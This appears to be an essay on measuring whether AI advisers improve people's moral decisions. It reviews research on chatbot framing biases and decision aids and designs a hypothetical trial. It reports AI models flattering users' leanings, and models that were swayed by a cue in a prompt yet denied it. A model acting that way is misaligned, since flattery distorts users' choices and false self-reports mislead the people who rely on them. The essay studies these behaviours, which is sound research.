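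A chatbot that people use for weeks may also learn about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third.

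Personalisation mattered less than one might expect. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and grew more willing to take its advice. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than the group without personalisation (d = −0.35 and −0.41), though the group with questionnaire profiles later caught up somewhat. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon, but this cannot explain the result for the group with conversation summaries, which had no earlier conversations to summarise on the first day. As the researchers note, the personalised chatbots also had different instructions, which may explain that result.

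Luettgau and colleagues found that personal details made people slightly more likely to report following advice. The two results need not conflict, since people in the other study said on the day whether they were willing to act, while people in this trial said weeks later whether they had.

After the five days, people were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before, except in the group with questionnaire profiles. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes common to all groups to repeated exposure. But no group went without a chatbot, so five days of thinking about one's relationships, or of answering the same questions about them, could have caused some of these changes.

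### When the right decision makes people feel worse

Most of these follow-ups measured how users felt or what they thought, and the closest any came to measuring consequences was measuring well-being. Well-being is a reasonable measure of advice about sleep or smoking, which mostly affects the person deciding, but a poor measure of moral improvement when doing the right thing requires sacrifice or benefits someone else.

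Suppose a nurse discovers her manager taking bribes from a supplier of fake medicines. *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations*, a review of research from low- and middle-income countries, describes people who lost their jobs after reporting such things and others who faced demotion, psychiatric referral or false criminal charges. If 100 nurses in this position consulted an adviser, it might persuade ten who would have kept quiet to report. If each of the ten then lost one standard deviation of well-being, the average across all 100 would fall by 0.1 standard deviations, slightly more than the immediate difference in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. An adviser that talked ten nurses out of reporting would raise the average by the same amount. An evaluator who looked only at the nurses' well-being would therefore choose the second adviser,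 even though patients would go on taking fake medicines.

*Moral identity in relation to emotional well-being*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found that people who see moral values as central to who they are tend to be happier and to find more meaning in life. This is a correlation, so happy people may find it easier to be good. Even if a moral life is happier in the long run, a particular decision can still be painful for much longer than three weeks.

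Claire might be miserable for weeks after confessing to her partner, and feel much better if she never told him. Measuring his well-being as well as hers would help, but he too might be happier not knowing, and many people think he has a right to the truth anyway. The researchers could ask Claire whether she is glad she told him, so that she can consider honesty as well as happiness, but the adviser may have influenced how much she values each.

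## Testing decisions against the person's own standards

Researchers can ask Claire whether she is glad she confessed without deciding for themselves whether confessing was right. They can also test other decisions without judging which choice was right, by checking whether a person's judgments agree with each other, with values the person held beforehand, or with the person's later view. These checks can conflict, as they did over Nadia's laptop.

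### Asking the same question in two ways

A consistency test presents one choice in two logically equivalent forms. People in Nadia's position might first answer "Should I sell to the stranger?" and, two weeks later, answer "Should I turn the stranger down?" among other cases. Anyone who answers "no" to both has reversed, since the first answer keeps the promise to the cousin and the second breaks it. The evaluator compares how many people reverse with and without an adviser.

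If one option is right and the other wrong, every reversal contains exactly one mistake. So if a share r of people reverse, at least r/2 of everyone's answers are wrong, whichever option is right. With 30 reversals among 100 people who each answer twice, at least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong.

People and chatbots sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, so researchers need to repeat some cases word for word to see how often answers change without any rewording. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgments of everyday dilemmas from four models. Superficial rewording changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts, but the models also gave different verdicts on unchanged text 4 to 13 percent of the time, so the rewording may have had no effect. Telling the same story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent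 of the verdicts, well above that range.

### Chatbots that prefer "no"

Researchers have mostly run these tests on AI advisers, with people as a comparison. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first study compared the models with 285 US adults on 22 problems. Some problems set self-interest against the common good, and others the best overall outcome against a moral rule. Two preregistered studies, with 474 and 491 people, then used reworded dilemmas and everyday conflicts from Reddit.

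404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the main finding with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The question can be whether you leave the call to help or whether you stay on it rather than help, and the models tended to answer "no" to such questions under either wording. In the Reddit cases, people's answers differed between the two wordings by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while the four models' answers differed by an average of 9.8 to 33.7 points.

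The models also favoured inaction more than people did. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it did and 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

The preference for "no" is the more damaging result, because nobody's moral theory makes the right answer depend on which way round the question is asked. A preference for inaction could be principled, since many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) weakens that defence by reporting that the models leaned towards doing nothing whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Someone who objected to breaking rules would want to act when inaction broke one.

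Both biases may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the version without that training did not, nor did a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. If chatbot training is the source, the user ratings that developers rely on in it did not prevent the biases and may have caused them.

### Newer models

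The four models are now old, but newer models still have the problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some at several levels of reasoning, in 1.35 million trials. Huang scored bias from −1 (always answering "no") to +1 (always answering "yes"). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning switched off. Huang also varied which answer came first, which split this score into −0.70 for the word "no" and −0.21 for its position. Switching on reasoning moved the total 0.70 closer to zero.

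GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model leaned by 0.42 towards whichever label meant agreeing with the question. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning level had at least one measurable bias of this sort, and the newest models were not consistently the least biased.

Huang's last experiment is the most relevant to advice because users rarely ask for a one-word answer. The models read the dilemma and both options, then wrote free-form answers saying what they would do. They chose an option in 97.5 percent of replies, and their choices largely matched their numerical ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). So the bias seems to come mainly from the answer format, and a chatbot may have a fairly stable view that its answers to yes-no questions don't reflect. But Huang's prompts presented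 both options neutrally, while a user who types "Should I back out of the sale?" mentions only one.

Other remarks in a user's prompt can also affect a model's answer. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added short cues to moral-choice problems, such as a remark that the user would personally prefer one option. The cues shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average across three sets of problems. Some shifts went against the cue, and in 78 percent of those cases the model identified the cue when asked but denied that it had made any difference. Asking a chatbot whether the phrasing influenced it therefore can't replace trying another phrasing.

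Models differ widely in how often they contradict themselves, so an evaluator can't assume that one chatbot's result holds for another. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), the rate ranged from almost zero to 78 percent when only the framing of the prompt changed. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that negative wordings raised endorsement by about 62 percentage points in open-source models and 17 in US commercial ones, with no clear change in Chinese models.

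### When two versions are not really equivalent

A consistency test relies on the evaluator's judgment that two versions are morally the same. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a University of Waterloo study in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. In one version, the pause would be a new policy. In the other, it already exists and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. Across 24 such scenarios, with trade-offs from 1 to 100 percent, six chatbots recommended adopting new policies about 34 percent of the time and keeping existing ones about 70 percent of the time. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

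This is probably a bias, because a gap that large is hard to justify across so many cases. But repealing a policy also disrupts people who have planned around it, so an adviser might reasonably treat the two versions a little differently. An adviser would have no such reason to treat "Should I sell to the stranger?" and "Should I turn the stranger down?" differently. The safest test pairs differ only in logic or grammar, and evaluators who use other pairs should publish them so that readers can reject any they don't consider equivalent.

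None of this shows how the advice affects the people who take it. Someone who follows an adviser that always answers "no" will reverse their decision whenever the question is reworded so that "no" means the opposite choice, so this bias could make people less consistent than they were alone. Maier told Dolan that the team had not examined how users react. Whether AI advice makes people's moral judgments more or less consistent is still unknown, although an experiment to test it would be cheap.

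### The objection that one can be consistently wrong

Consistent answers can still be wrong, and training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a small Google model for the moral arguments it judged to be best. After this training, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6 percent of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3 percent. But it sided with whichever party was narrating a conflict almost as often as before (44.0 percent, down from 45.3), and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. Similarly, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) warn in their paper's title that less biased models "are not necessarily better decision makers".

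The objection is right about what consistency can prove, but it doesn't make the test useless. A reversal still shows that something went wrong. And with a modest extra premise, fewer reversals can also be evidence of improvement. Suppose that each answer has a probability e of being wrong, and that mistakes on the two versions are independent. A person reverses when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, so

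r = 2e(1 − e)

If advice lowers the error rate e from 0.2 to 0.1, reversals fall from 32 to 18 percent. An error rate of 0.9 would also produce 18 percent, so the evaluator has to assume that people are right more often than wrong both before and after the advice.

The main weakness of this test is that it assumes people's mistakes on the two versions of a case are independent. An adviser that gives everyone the same wrong verdict on both versions removes reversals without correcting the mistakes. Researchers can reduce this problem by letting people discuss one set of cases with the adviser and then testing them on new cases without it. If people still reverse less often, they aren't repeating verdicts they were given, but they may have learned to apply a bad rule consistently, such as always taking the higher offer.

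### How medicine evaluates choices with no best option

For decades, doctors have had to evaluate decisions without a correct answer to compare them against. A man with early prostate cancer can choose between treatments with different side effects, and no option is best for everyone. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites for such choices. According to Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, they state the decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help people work out what matters most to them.

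The measure closest to improvement is value-choice agreement, or whether people choose the option that fits their own values. A common version for medical screening, the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, combines eight knowledge questions, four ratings of the person's attitude to the test, and a record of whether they took it. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring, which counts a choice as informed if the person has good knowledge and acts in line with their attitude. Among people who understand the test, those who dislike the idea and decline score as well as those who like it and accept.

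The cut-offs can produce odd results. An attitude counts as positive only if the total score is above the median, which is 22 in the version that Sprosen and colleagues describe. Someone who averages 5 on the four seven-point ratings leans in favour of the test, but their total is 20, so they count as opposed to it. If they take the test, the measure records a choice against their values.

The Decisional Conflict Scale instead measures how people feel about a choice. It has 16 statements about feeling informed, being clear about one's values, having support, feeling certain and having decided well. UC San Diego's list of the items includes "My decision shows what is most important for me". People answer each from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), and

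Conflict = 100 × total / 64

A person who answers "agree" to everything scores 25. According to Pozzar, Berry and Hong (2019), in *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales*, people at or below that score tend to follow through on their decisions, and people above about 38 tend to put them off. Pozzar and colleagues also found that the items about support fit together poorly, so a change in that part of the score means little.

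People complete the Decision Regret Scale after they have lived with their choice. It has five statements, including that the decision was right and that the person would make it again, and its scores also range from 0 to 100.

### What the trials of decision aids found

The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), pools 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 different decisions. It compares decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

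| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | 95% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 |
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | +11.9 | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed (0 to 100) | −10.0 | −12.3 to −7.7 | 58 |
| Conflict from unclear values (0 to 100) | −7.9 | −9.7 to −6.0 | 55 |
| Regret (0 to 100) | −1.2 | −3.1 to 0.6 | 22 |

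The first row is the most impressive, but it may not mean that people chose more in line with their values. Many trials combine knowledge and fit with values into one score, so better knowledge alone can raise it. Suppose that 80 percent of people act in line with their attitude with or without an aid, and that the aid raises the share with good knowledge from 40 to 70 percent. If knowledge and acting in line with one's attitude are unrelated, informed choices rise from 32 to 56 percent, which is exactly 1.75 times as many, although the fit between values and choices has not changed. The reviewers also have only moderate confidence in this result, because only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it. Sprosen and colleagues likewise found that trials often don't measure fit with values. In one earlier review of 49 trials, 36 measured knowledge and 12 measured fit with values, even though most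 definitions of a good decision include both.

The result for regret is precise enough that an average benefit of more than about three points in 100 is unlikely. Perhaps few patients regret their choices anyway, or people make peace with whatever they chose. In either case, an evaluator who measured only regret would have found no benefit from the aids, even though people clearly learned a great deal from them.

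People can also make better choices without feeling surer of them. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested an exercise meant to help patients work out their values. It improved the fit between values and choices, but patients felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted. With AI advisers, the greater danger is that people will feel surer without choosing better. The psychologists Janis and Mann, whose work lies behind the Decisional Conflict Scale, held that people make mistakes because they want to escape the stress of a hard choice quickly. A confident chatbot offers that escape. In the experiments by Shaw and Nave, access to an often mistaken chatbot raised people's confidence, and it would presumably have lowered their decisional conflict too.

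The timing of the scale also matters, because a person who has just heard a good argument against their plan may be both more conflicted and better able to decide. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* found that most studies did not report when in the decision process they used the scale, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

### What transfers to moral choices

Researchers have also used the scale outside medical treatment. The trial protocol *A decision aid to assist decisions on disclosure of mental health status* uses it for people deciding whether to tell an employer about a mental health condition, a choice that involves candour as well as self-interest.

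The method would also apply to moral choices. In a hypothetical case, Priya discovers that a friend at work has claimed expenses for trips he never made. Before she consults an adviser, researchers ask her to divide 100 points among the values that matter to her, and she gives 50 to honesty at work, 30 to loyalty and 20 to keeping her job safe. She then rates how well each option serves each value, from 0 to 10.

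| Option | Honesty (50) | Loyalty (30) | Job (20) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report him | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Talk to him first | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.6 |

According to her own weights, Priya should talk to him first. If an adviser persuades her to report him at once, the fit between her values and her choice falls by 0.8. But if she had rated talking to him 4 for honesty instead of 6, that option would have scored 5.6, less than reporting him. Small differences in the ratings can reverse the result, so researchers should count only clear gaps between scores. Weights also misrepresent anyone who thinks some duties should never be traded against other values. If Priya believes she must never cover up a theft, a high score for loyalty should not outweigh that duty, however high it is.

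A greater obstacle is that patients mostly decide for themselves. In the 20-year review of the Decisional Conflict Scale, people made 87 percent of the decisions on their own behalf. Other people have little standing to object if a patient prefers a shorter life without side effects, but Priya's employer, who is paying for the trips, does have standing. An embezzler who knows the facts, has clear values and feels no regret would score very well on all three medical measures.

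Measures of knowledge transfer best to moral advice. Researchers can test whether Priya knows what her company's rules require and what happens to people who report. Both her friend's defenders and his critics would want her to know these things. Few experiments on AI moral advice have included such a test.

### Better off as judged by themselves

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein held that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Nudges are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything. An evaluator can apply the same criterion to moral advice by asking for reflective endorsement, which means asking people later whether they stand by a decision. Some months later, people learn how things turned out for everyone involved, read the best case for each side in random order, and say whether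 they would decide the same way again.

The questions need careful wording, because a bad outcome can be due to luck. Someone who lends a friend money for rent and later discovers that he gambled it away may wish they had refused, but still think the loan was right given what they knew. Researchers should ask both whether the decision was right at the time and whether the person would repeat it given what they know now. They should also remind people what the adviser told them, since the volunteers who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues remembered their own requests poorly.

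The main difficulty is that advice may change the values people later use to judge their decisions. Tomas, another invented example, has an ill father and an offer of a job abroad. He has always put family first. An adviser tells him that he has his own life to lead, and he goes. A year later he says he is glad, and that he used to exaggerate what children owe their parents. Had the adviser told him to stay, he might have spent the year at his father's bedside and been just as glad, with a stronger sense of duty than before. Whichever decision he made, he would judge it the better one, so the criterion can't rank them.

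In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2018), Sunstein argues that the criterion works well when people already have clear preferences that a nudge helps them satisfy, and often when a nudge helps them overcome a lack of self-control. But it leaves several options open when people would be content with the results of more than one nudge, or when the nudge itself produces their later preferences. In those cases, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when nobody steers them. Looking at welfare again requires a standard of what is good for people, so the second suggestion is more useful to an evaluator who wants to avoid one.

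Moral advice probably falls into the difficult category more often than pension advice does. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, chatbots shifted people's moral inclinations for at least two weeks. And unlike a default setting on a pension form, a chatbot gives reasons, which might lead someone to revise their values.

Such revisions are not always harmful. If Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat, learns how farms keep pigs and comes to care more about animals, it is not obvious that an evaluator should judge her new diet by her old values. An evaluator who always used people's earlier values would count all moral growth as failure, but always using their later values would reward indoctrination.

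### Checks for changed standards

The simplest precaution is to record people's values before they receive any advice, as in Priya's case, and to judge the decision by both those values and the ones they hold afterward. If the advised decision does better by both, changed standards cannot explain the result. If it does better only by the later values, the evaluator has to ask what changed them. It is acceptable for values to change because of new facts that the person could check, but not because a chatbot kept repeating a claim. The recorded values should concern concrete trade-offs, such as how much income someone would give up to live near a sick parent, rather than general statements such as "family matters", which almost everyone will agree with.

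Researchers can also ask people who never used the adviser to review the decisions. They give a large pool of people the same values questionnaire, find someone whose answers closely match Tomas's, and show that person the facts of his case but not the conversation. The reviewer then says which choice someone with those values ought to make. Suppose that 70 of 100 unaided people and 90 of 100 advised people later stand by their decisions, while their matched reviewers approve of 60 of the unaided decisions and 72 of the advised ones. Approval is 20 points higher with advice when people judge their own decisions, but 12 points higher when reviewers judge them. The 8-point difference may mean that the advice changed people's standards, or that the reviewers lacked relevant facts, such as how Tomas and his father get on. Reviewers also find it easier to recommend a sacrifice they won't have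 to make themselves.

Opposite advice offers a check that needs no values questionnaire. Imagine that researchers randomly advise 100 people with a choice like Tomas's to go and another 100 to stay. In the first group 65 go, and in the second 35 do, so the advice decided the matter for about 30 people in 100, assuming that nobody does the opposite of what the adviser recommends. Suppose that these people have fixed standards that favour one option. Those whose standards favour staying will regret their choice if they were told to go, and the rest will regret it if they were told to stay. Since the groups are alike, the two numbers of regrets should add up to at least 30. If only 10 people in each group regret their choice, at least 10 expected regrets are missing. In general, later approval is suspect when

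regrets after advice to go + regrets after advice to stay < difference in the number who go

Missing regrets show that an evaluator can't take approval at face value, and the evaluator doesn't need a view about what Tomas owes his father to see this. They don't prove that the adviser changed anyone's values, because some people may have found the options equally good, or defended their choice to themselves as people do after any hard decision. For ethical reasons, researchers should try this test on choices much less serious than Tomas's.

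### Advisers that ask questions

An adviser that asks questions instead of giving verdicts might help people apply their own standards without replacing those standards. Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant partly for this reason, and *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that other scholars also want such systems to help people reflect rather than make moral judgments for them.

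There is little evidence for this design. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to an AI adviser that asks questions or one that gives verdicts, and then compared their moral decisions by any of the measures above. Cheng and colleagues had people choose between more and less directive replies, but did not measure how either kind of reply affected people's decisions.

In the closest experiment, reported in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. One version of an AI system explained what was wrong with a statement, and another turned the same information into a question. People who got the questions were better at spotting flawed statements than those who got the explanations or no help. This is encouraging, since flawed arguments also mislead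 people in moral decisions. But the task had right answers, and the AI's questions always pointed to the correct ones.

Decision aids also provide some indirect support. They set out the options and ask people what matters to them, so they resemble a Socratic assistant more than a chatbot that gives a ruling. The Cochrane results therefore suggest that people can learn a lot and become clearer about their values without being told what to do. Unlike an AI assistant, however, a leaflet can't respond to what a patient says, so it can't flatter them or steer the conversation.

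An adviser can favor one choice through the questions it asks. "Have you thought about how your father will manage?" and "Have you thought about how you will feel in ten years if you turn this down?" are both fair questions, but an adviser that asks only one of them is taking a side. Tomas might be less likely to resist this influence, because he would think he had reached the conclusion himself. Researchers studying advisers that ask questions should therefore have independent raters check which choice the questions favor, and should test for changed standards just as they would with an adviser that told him to go.

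## Designing a trial that could show improvement

A hypothetical trial can combine these methods. Owen pledged £100 to sponsor his colleague Bea in a race for a hospice. She has finished the race, and he has a month to pay. He would now rather spend the money on a weekend away, and nobody can force him to pay. The fundraising website invites people in his position to join a trial before they decide. They can pay anything from nothing to the full £100, and the website records the amount.

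The researchers leave out anyone who would struggle to pay their bills, and anyone whose runner dropped out or released them from the pledge. Almost everyone would agree that the remaining sponsors ought to pay. The researchers state this in advance as the trial's moral premise.

The closest precedent is *Heads or Tails*, in which Levitt (2016) invited people struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, to a website that tossed a virtual coin for them. The study analysed 22,511 tosses. Two months later, people whose toss favoured a change were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made it than people whose toss favoured no change. For the most important decisions, the gap was 11 points. The participants had volunteered to use a coin toss as advice, so most people would probably be harder to sway. But the study shows that researchers can randomise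 an influence on serious choices without forcing anyone to follow it.

Like Levitt, the researchers recruit people who are still undecided. Advice can hardly change a decision someone has firmly made, so including such people would make any effect harder to detect. The drawback is that the results apply only to undecided people.

### Five groups

A computer randomly assigns each sponsor to one of five groups. One group gets no advice. Another spends 15 minutes writing about the choice. The other three spend 15 minutes in a text chat, one with a trained volunteer, one with an AI that says what the person ought to do and why, and one with the same AI instructed to ask questions and never give a verdict.

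| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Writing and no advice | The effect of spending time on the choice |
| AI verdict and no advice | The whole effect of being offered AI advice |
| AI verdict and writing | What the AI adds to time spent thinking |
| AI verdict and a person | Whether the AI does better than a human adviser |
| AI verdict and AI questions | The effect of being given a verdict |

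*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) shows why the group without advice matters. In the experiment, 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, and said which way they were leaning. They then made their choice after no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chat. The more sycophantic model brought them together less. If the researchers had compared only the two chatbots, they might have concluded that sycophantic AI drives people apart, but comparison with the group without a chat showed that neither chatbot had detectably done so.

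Comparison with the writing group tests whether people need an adviser or only 15 minutes to think. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the narrowing was unrelated to how long people chatted or how many questions the AI asked, which suggests that extra reflection did not cause it. But people partly chose how long to chat, so this is weaker evidence than a randomly assigned writing task would provide.

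In the donation study, more than a third of the people who chatted with a human did not believe they were talking to one, so the volunteers who act as human advisers could greet participants by video before the text chat. The groups should also use the same chat window. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to keep everything except the AI identical, because otherwise the effect of a better interface could be mistaken for the effect of better advice.

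### A live conversation with a recorded model

In the donation study, GPT-5.5's advice in live chats was very different from its direct answer. Showing everyone in the AI group the same prewritten reply would be simpler than using live chats, but that reply might not resemble the advice people really get.

The drawback of live chats is that each participant helps to shape the conversation they have. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist soon calms it down, while the troll insults it and gets worse in return. Random assignment therefore lets researchers measure the effect of being assigned to a chatbot, but not the effect of anything in particular that came up in the chat. Suppose that sponsors pay more when the AI mentions the runner's feelings. Those sponsors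 may have already cared about the runner and brought her up themselves, which led the AI to mention her feelings. To test whether mentioning her feelings matters, the researchers would have to instruct the AI to do so in a randomly chosen half of the chats.

The researchers also need to know which model people talked to. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. One had noticed a model refusing more requests after an update and had no way to get the earlier version back. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that four new frontier models came out during one of its trials. Luettgau and colleagues recorded the dated version of GPT-4o that they used, so readers at least know which version the results apply to. It is safer to use a version that the provider agrees not to change.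 If the model changes anyway, filling all five groups at the same rate throughout the trial keeps the comparisons fair, but the result is an average across versions.

### Four outcomes, fixed before the data

The researchers publish their outcomes before they recruit anyone.

The first is the decision itself, measured as the number of pounds each sponsor has paid after a month, according to the website's records.

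The next measure is consistency. Two weeks after the chat, all participants judge new pairs of equivalent cases about promises, without an adviser. The researchers add a few cases in which breaking a promise is plainly right, such as missing a lunch to take an injured neighbour to hospital, to check whether the adviser has taught people to keep every promise.

After six months, sponsors say whether their decision was right and whether they would make it again.

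Finally, Bea, who does not know which group Owen was in, reports how fairly he treated her and whether she would rely on his word again. Owen has to agree to this before the random assignment, and the request must not reveal that he was wavering, so the website asks runners about all their sponsors. Some people will refuse. Only about 30 percent of Levitt's participants named a friend or relative whom the study could contact. Those who did were more likely to answer a follow-up survey themselves (77 percent compared with 58 percent), so they were probably more committed to the study. Requiring consent from everyone would make the sample less typical but would not bias the comparison between groups.

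Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, and measuring four outcomes for each gives 40 possible tests. If advice had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with p below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent. For this reason, most trials name a single primary outcome, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the main reporting standard for medical trials. In this trial, the primary outcome is the amount paid, and the primary comparison is between the AI verdict and no advice. The other three outcomes are secondary, and the remaining comparisons are exploratory. The AI guidelines recommend a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims, which would reduce the chance of at least one false positive from 87 percent to 18 percent.

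### When the standards disagree

The next table shows invented results for the primary comparison, with about 400 people in each group.

| Outcome | No advice | AI verdict | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount paid | £60 | £66 | +£6 (£3.3 to £8.7) |
| Reversals on paired cases | 24% | 22% | −2 points (−8 to 4) |
| Sponsors who stand by their decision | 80% | 70% | −10 points (−16 to −4) |
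| Runner's rating of fairness (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 5.4 | +0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |

The AI adviser led sponsors to pay more and runners to feel better treated, but fewer sponsors stood by their decision. The researchers should claim improvement only on the standards where they found it, name those standards, and report any conflict between standards as a finding. They should not average the four results into one score, because that would hide the conflict. They also can't say that consistency stayed the same, because the interval includes anything from an 8-point fall in reversals to a 4-point rise.

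The AI guidelines' template for stating results requires the population, the kind of access to AI, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. For this trial, the statement would read roughly: "Among UK adults undecided about a £100 pledge, assignment to a conversation with this version of the model raised payments by an average of £6 over one month, compared with no advice. The runners reported fairer treatment, but the share of sponsors who stood by their decision six months later was 10 percentage points lower." The claim "AI improves moral decisions" would not fit the template because it omits nearly all the required details.

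The conflict is also worth investigating. Perhaps the AI pressed people into paying and they later resented it. If so, sponsors in the question-asking group might pay slightly less but have fewer regrets about paying. Or some sponsors may have been poorer than they had admitted, and the drop in endorsement would then suggest that the moral premise was wrong for them.

### How many people the trial needs

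The formula for comparing two averages appears in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*:

n per group = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference that the researchers want to be able to detect. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a threshold of p < 0.05. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the true difference is δ. The confidence intervals in the donation study imply a standard deviation of about £25. To detect a difference of £5, the trial needs

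n = 2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 5² = 392

or 1,960 people across five groups. Halving the difference to £2.50 would quadruple these numbers. The choice of £5 is a judgment about what matters. It is the same amount of money as 5 more people in 100 paying in full instead of nothing.

The trial can be much smaller if the researchers ask everyone for a provisional choice before the advice and adjust for it. If ρ is the correlation between the first choice and the final one, the required number shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ². In the donation study, the first choice explained about 69 percent of the variance, or 68.7 percent before rounding, so

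n = 392 × (1 − 0.687) ≈ 123

That figure is probably too optimistic for Owen. Donors in that study made both choices within a few minutes, but he has a month to change his mind. Levitt asked people how likely they were to make a change before they tossed the coin. Of those who said they were certain to make it, only about 80 percent had done so two months later if the toss came up in favor of the change, and fewer than half if it came up against. The table shows how much the assumption matters.

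| Variance explained by the first choice | Per group, p < 0.05 | Per group, p < 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 392 | 666 |
| 40% | 235 | 399 |
| 69% | 123 | 208 |

A cautious plan would use the middle row and the stricter threshold, for about 2,000 people in total.

The standard deviation is uncertain too. If sponsors either paid in full or paid nothing, and 60 percent paid, the standard deviation would be £49 instead of £25, and the first calculation would give about 1,500 per group instead of 392. Researchers running one medical trial quoted in the CONSORT guide raised their target from 120 participants to 214 after finding that the standard deviation was 18 points rather than 14. *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (2025) proposes a method for updating the target partway through when researchers can't predict how much the adjustment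 will help. Researchers update the target without knowing which group anyone is in, so they can't stop or extend the trial to suit the result.

### Whether stating a first choice anchors people

Asking Owen for a provisional choice might change what he does. Once he has typed "£30", he may stick to it to seem consistent, or come to think of himself as someone who pays £30. Fresh and Shin cite research in which people's statements shape their later beliefs and behaviour. Such anchoring would make the trial understate the advice's effect on people who consult a chatbot before making a choice.

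The researchers must therefore ask all five groups, including the one that gets no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann did this, but the donation study did not. The researchers should also hide the answers from the adviser, because a sycophantic AI could tailor its advice to agree with them.

Asking everyone keeps the comparison fair but doesn't remove the anchoring. To measure it, the researchers could ask a random half of each group and see whether advice has a larger effect on the other half. But with 400 people per group, the margin of error on that difference would be about £6, more than the whole effect they hope to detect. A separate pilot study would be a better way to test for anchoring. They could also replace the direct question with a less committing one, such as how much of their past pledges people have paid. The answers would predict the final payment less well, so the trial would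 need more people.

### Analysing people by the group they were assigned to

Some people assigned to the AI will close the window after one message. The main analysis should still count them in the AI group, to avoid comparing people who follow advice with people who don't.

Levitt's results show how much this can matter. Two months after the toss, people who had made a change were happier than those who had not. But when Levitt used only the differences produced by the coin, the estimated effect of making a change was close to zero. By six months, that estimate had risen to about half a point on a ten-point scale. In the journal version, Levitt (2021) reports that, for important decisions, people whose coin came up for change were also more satisfied with what they had decided.

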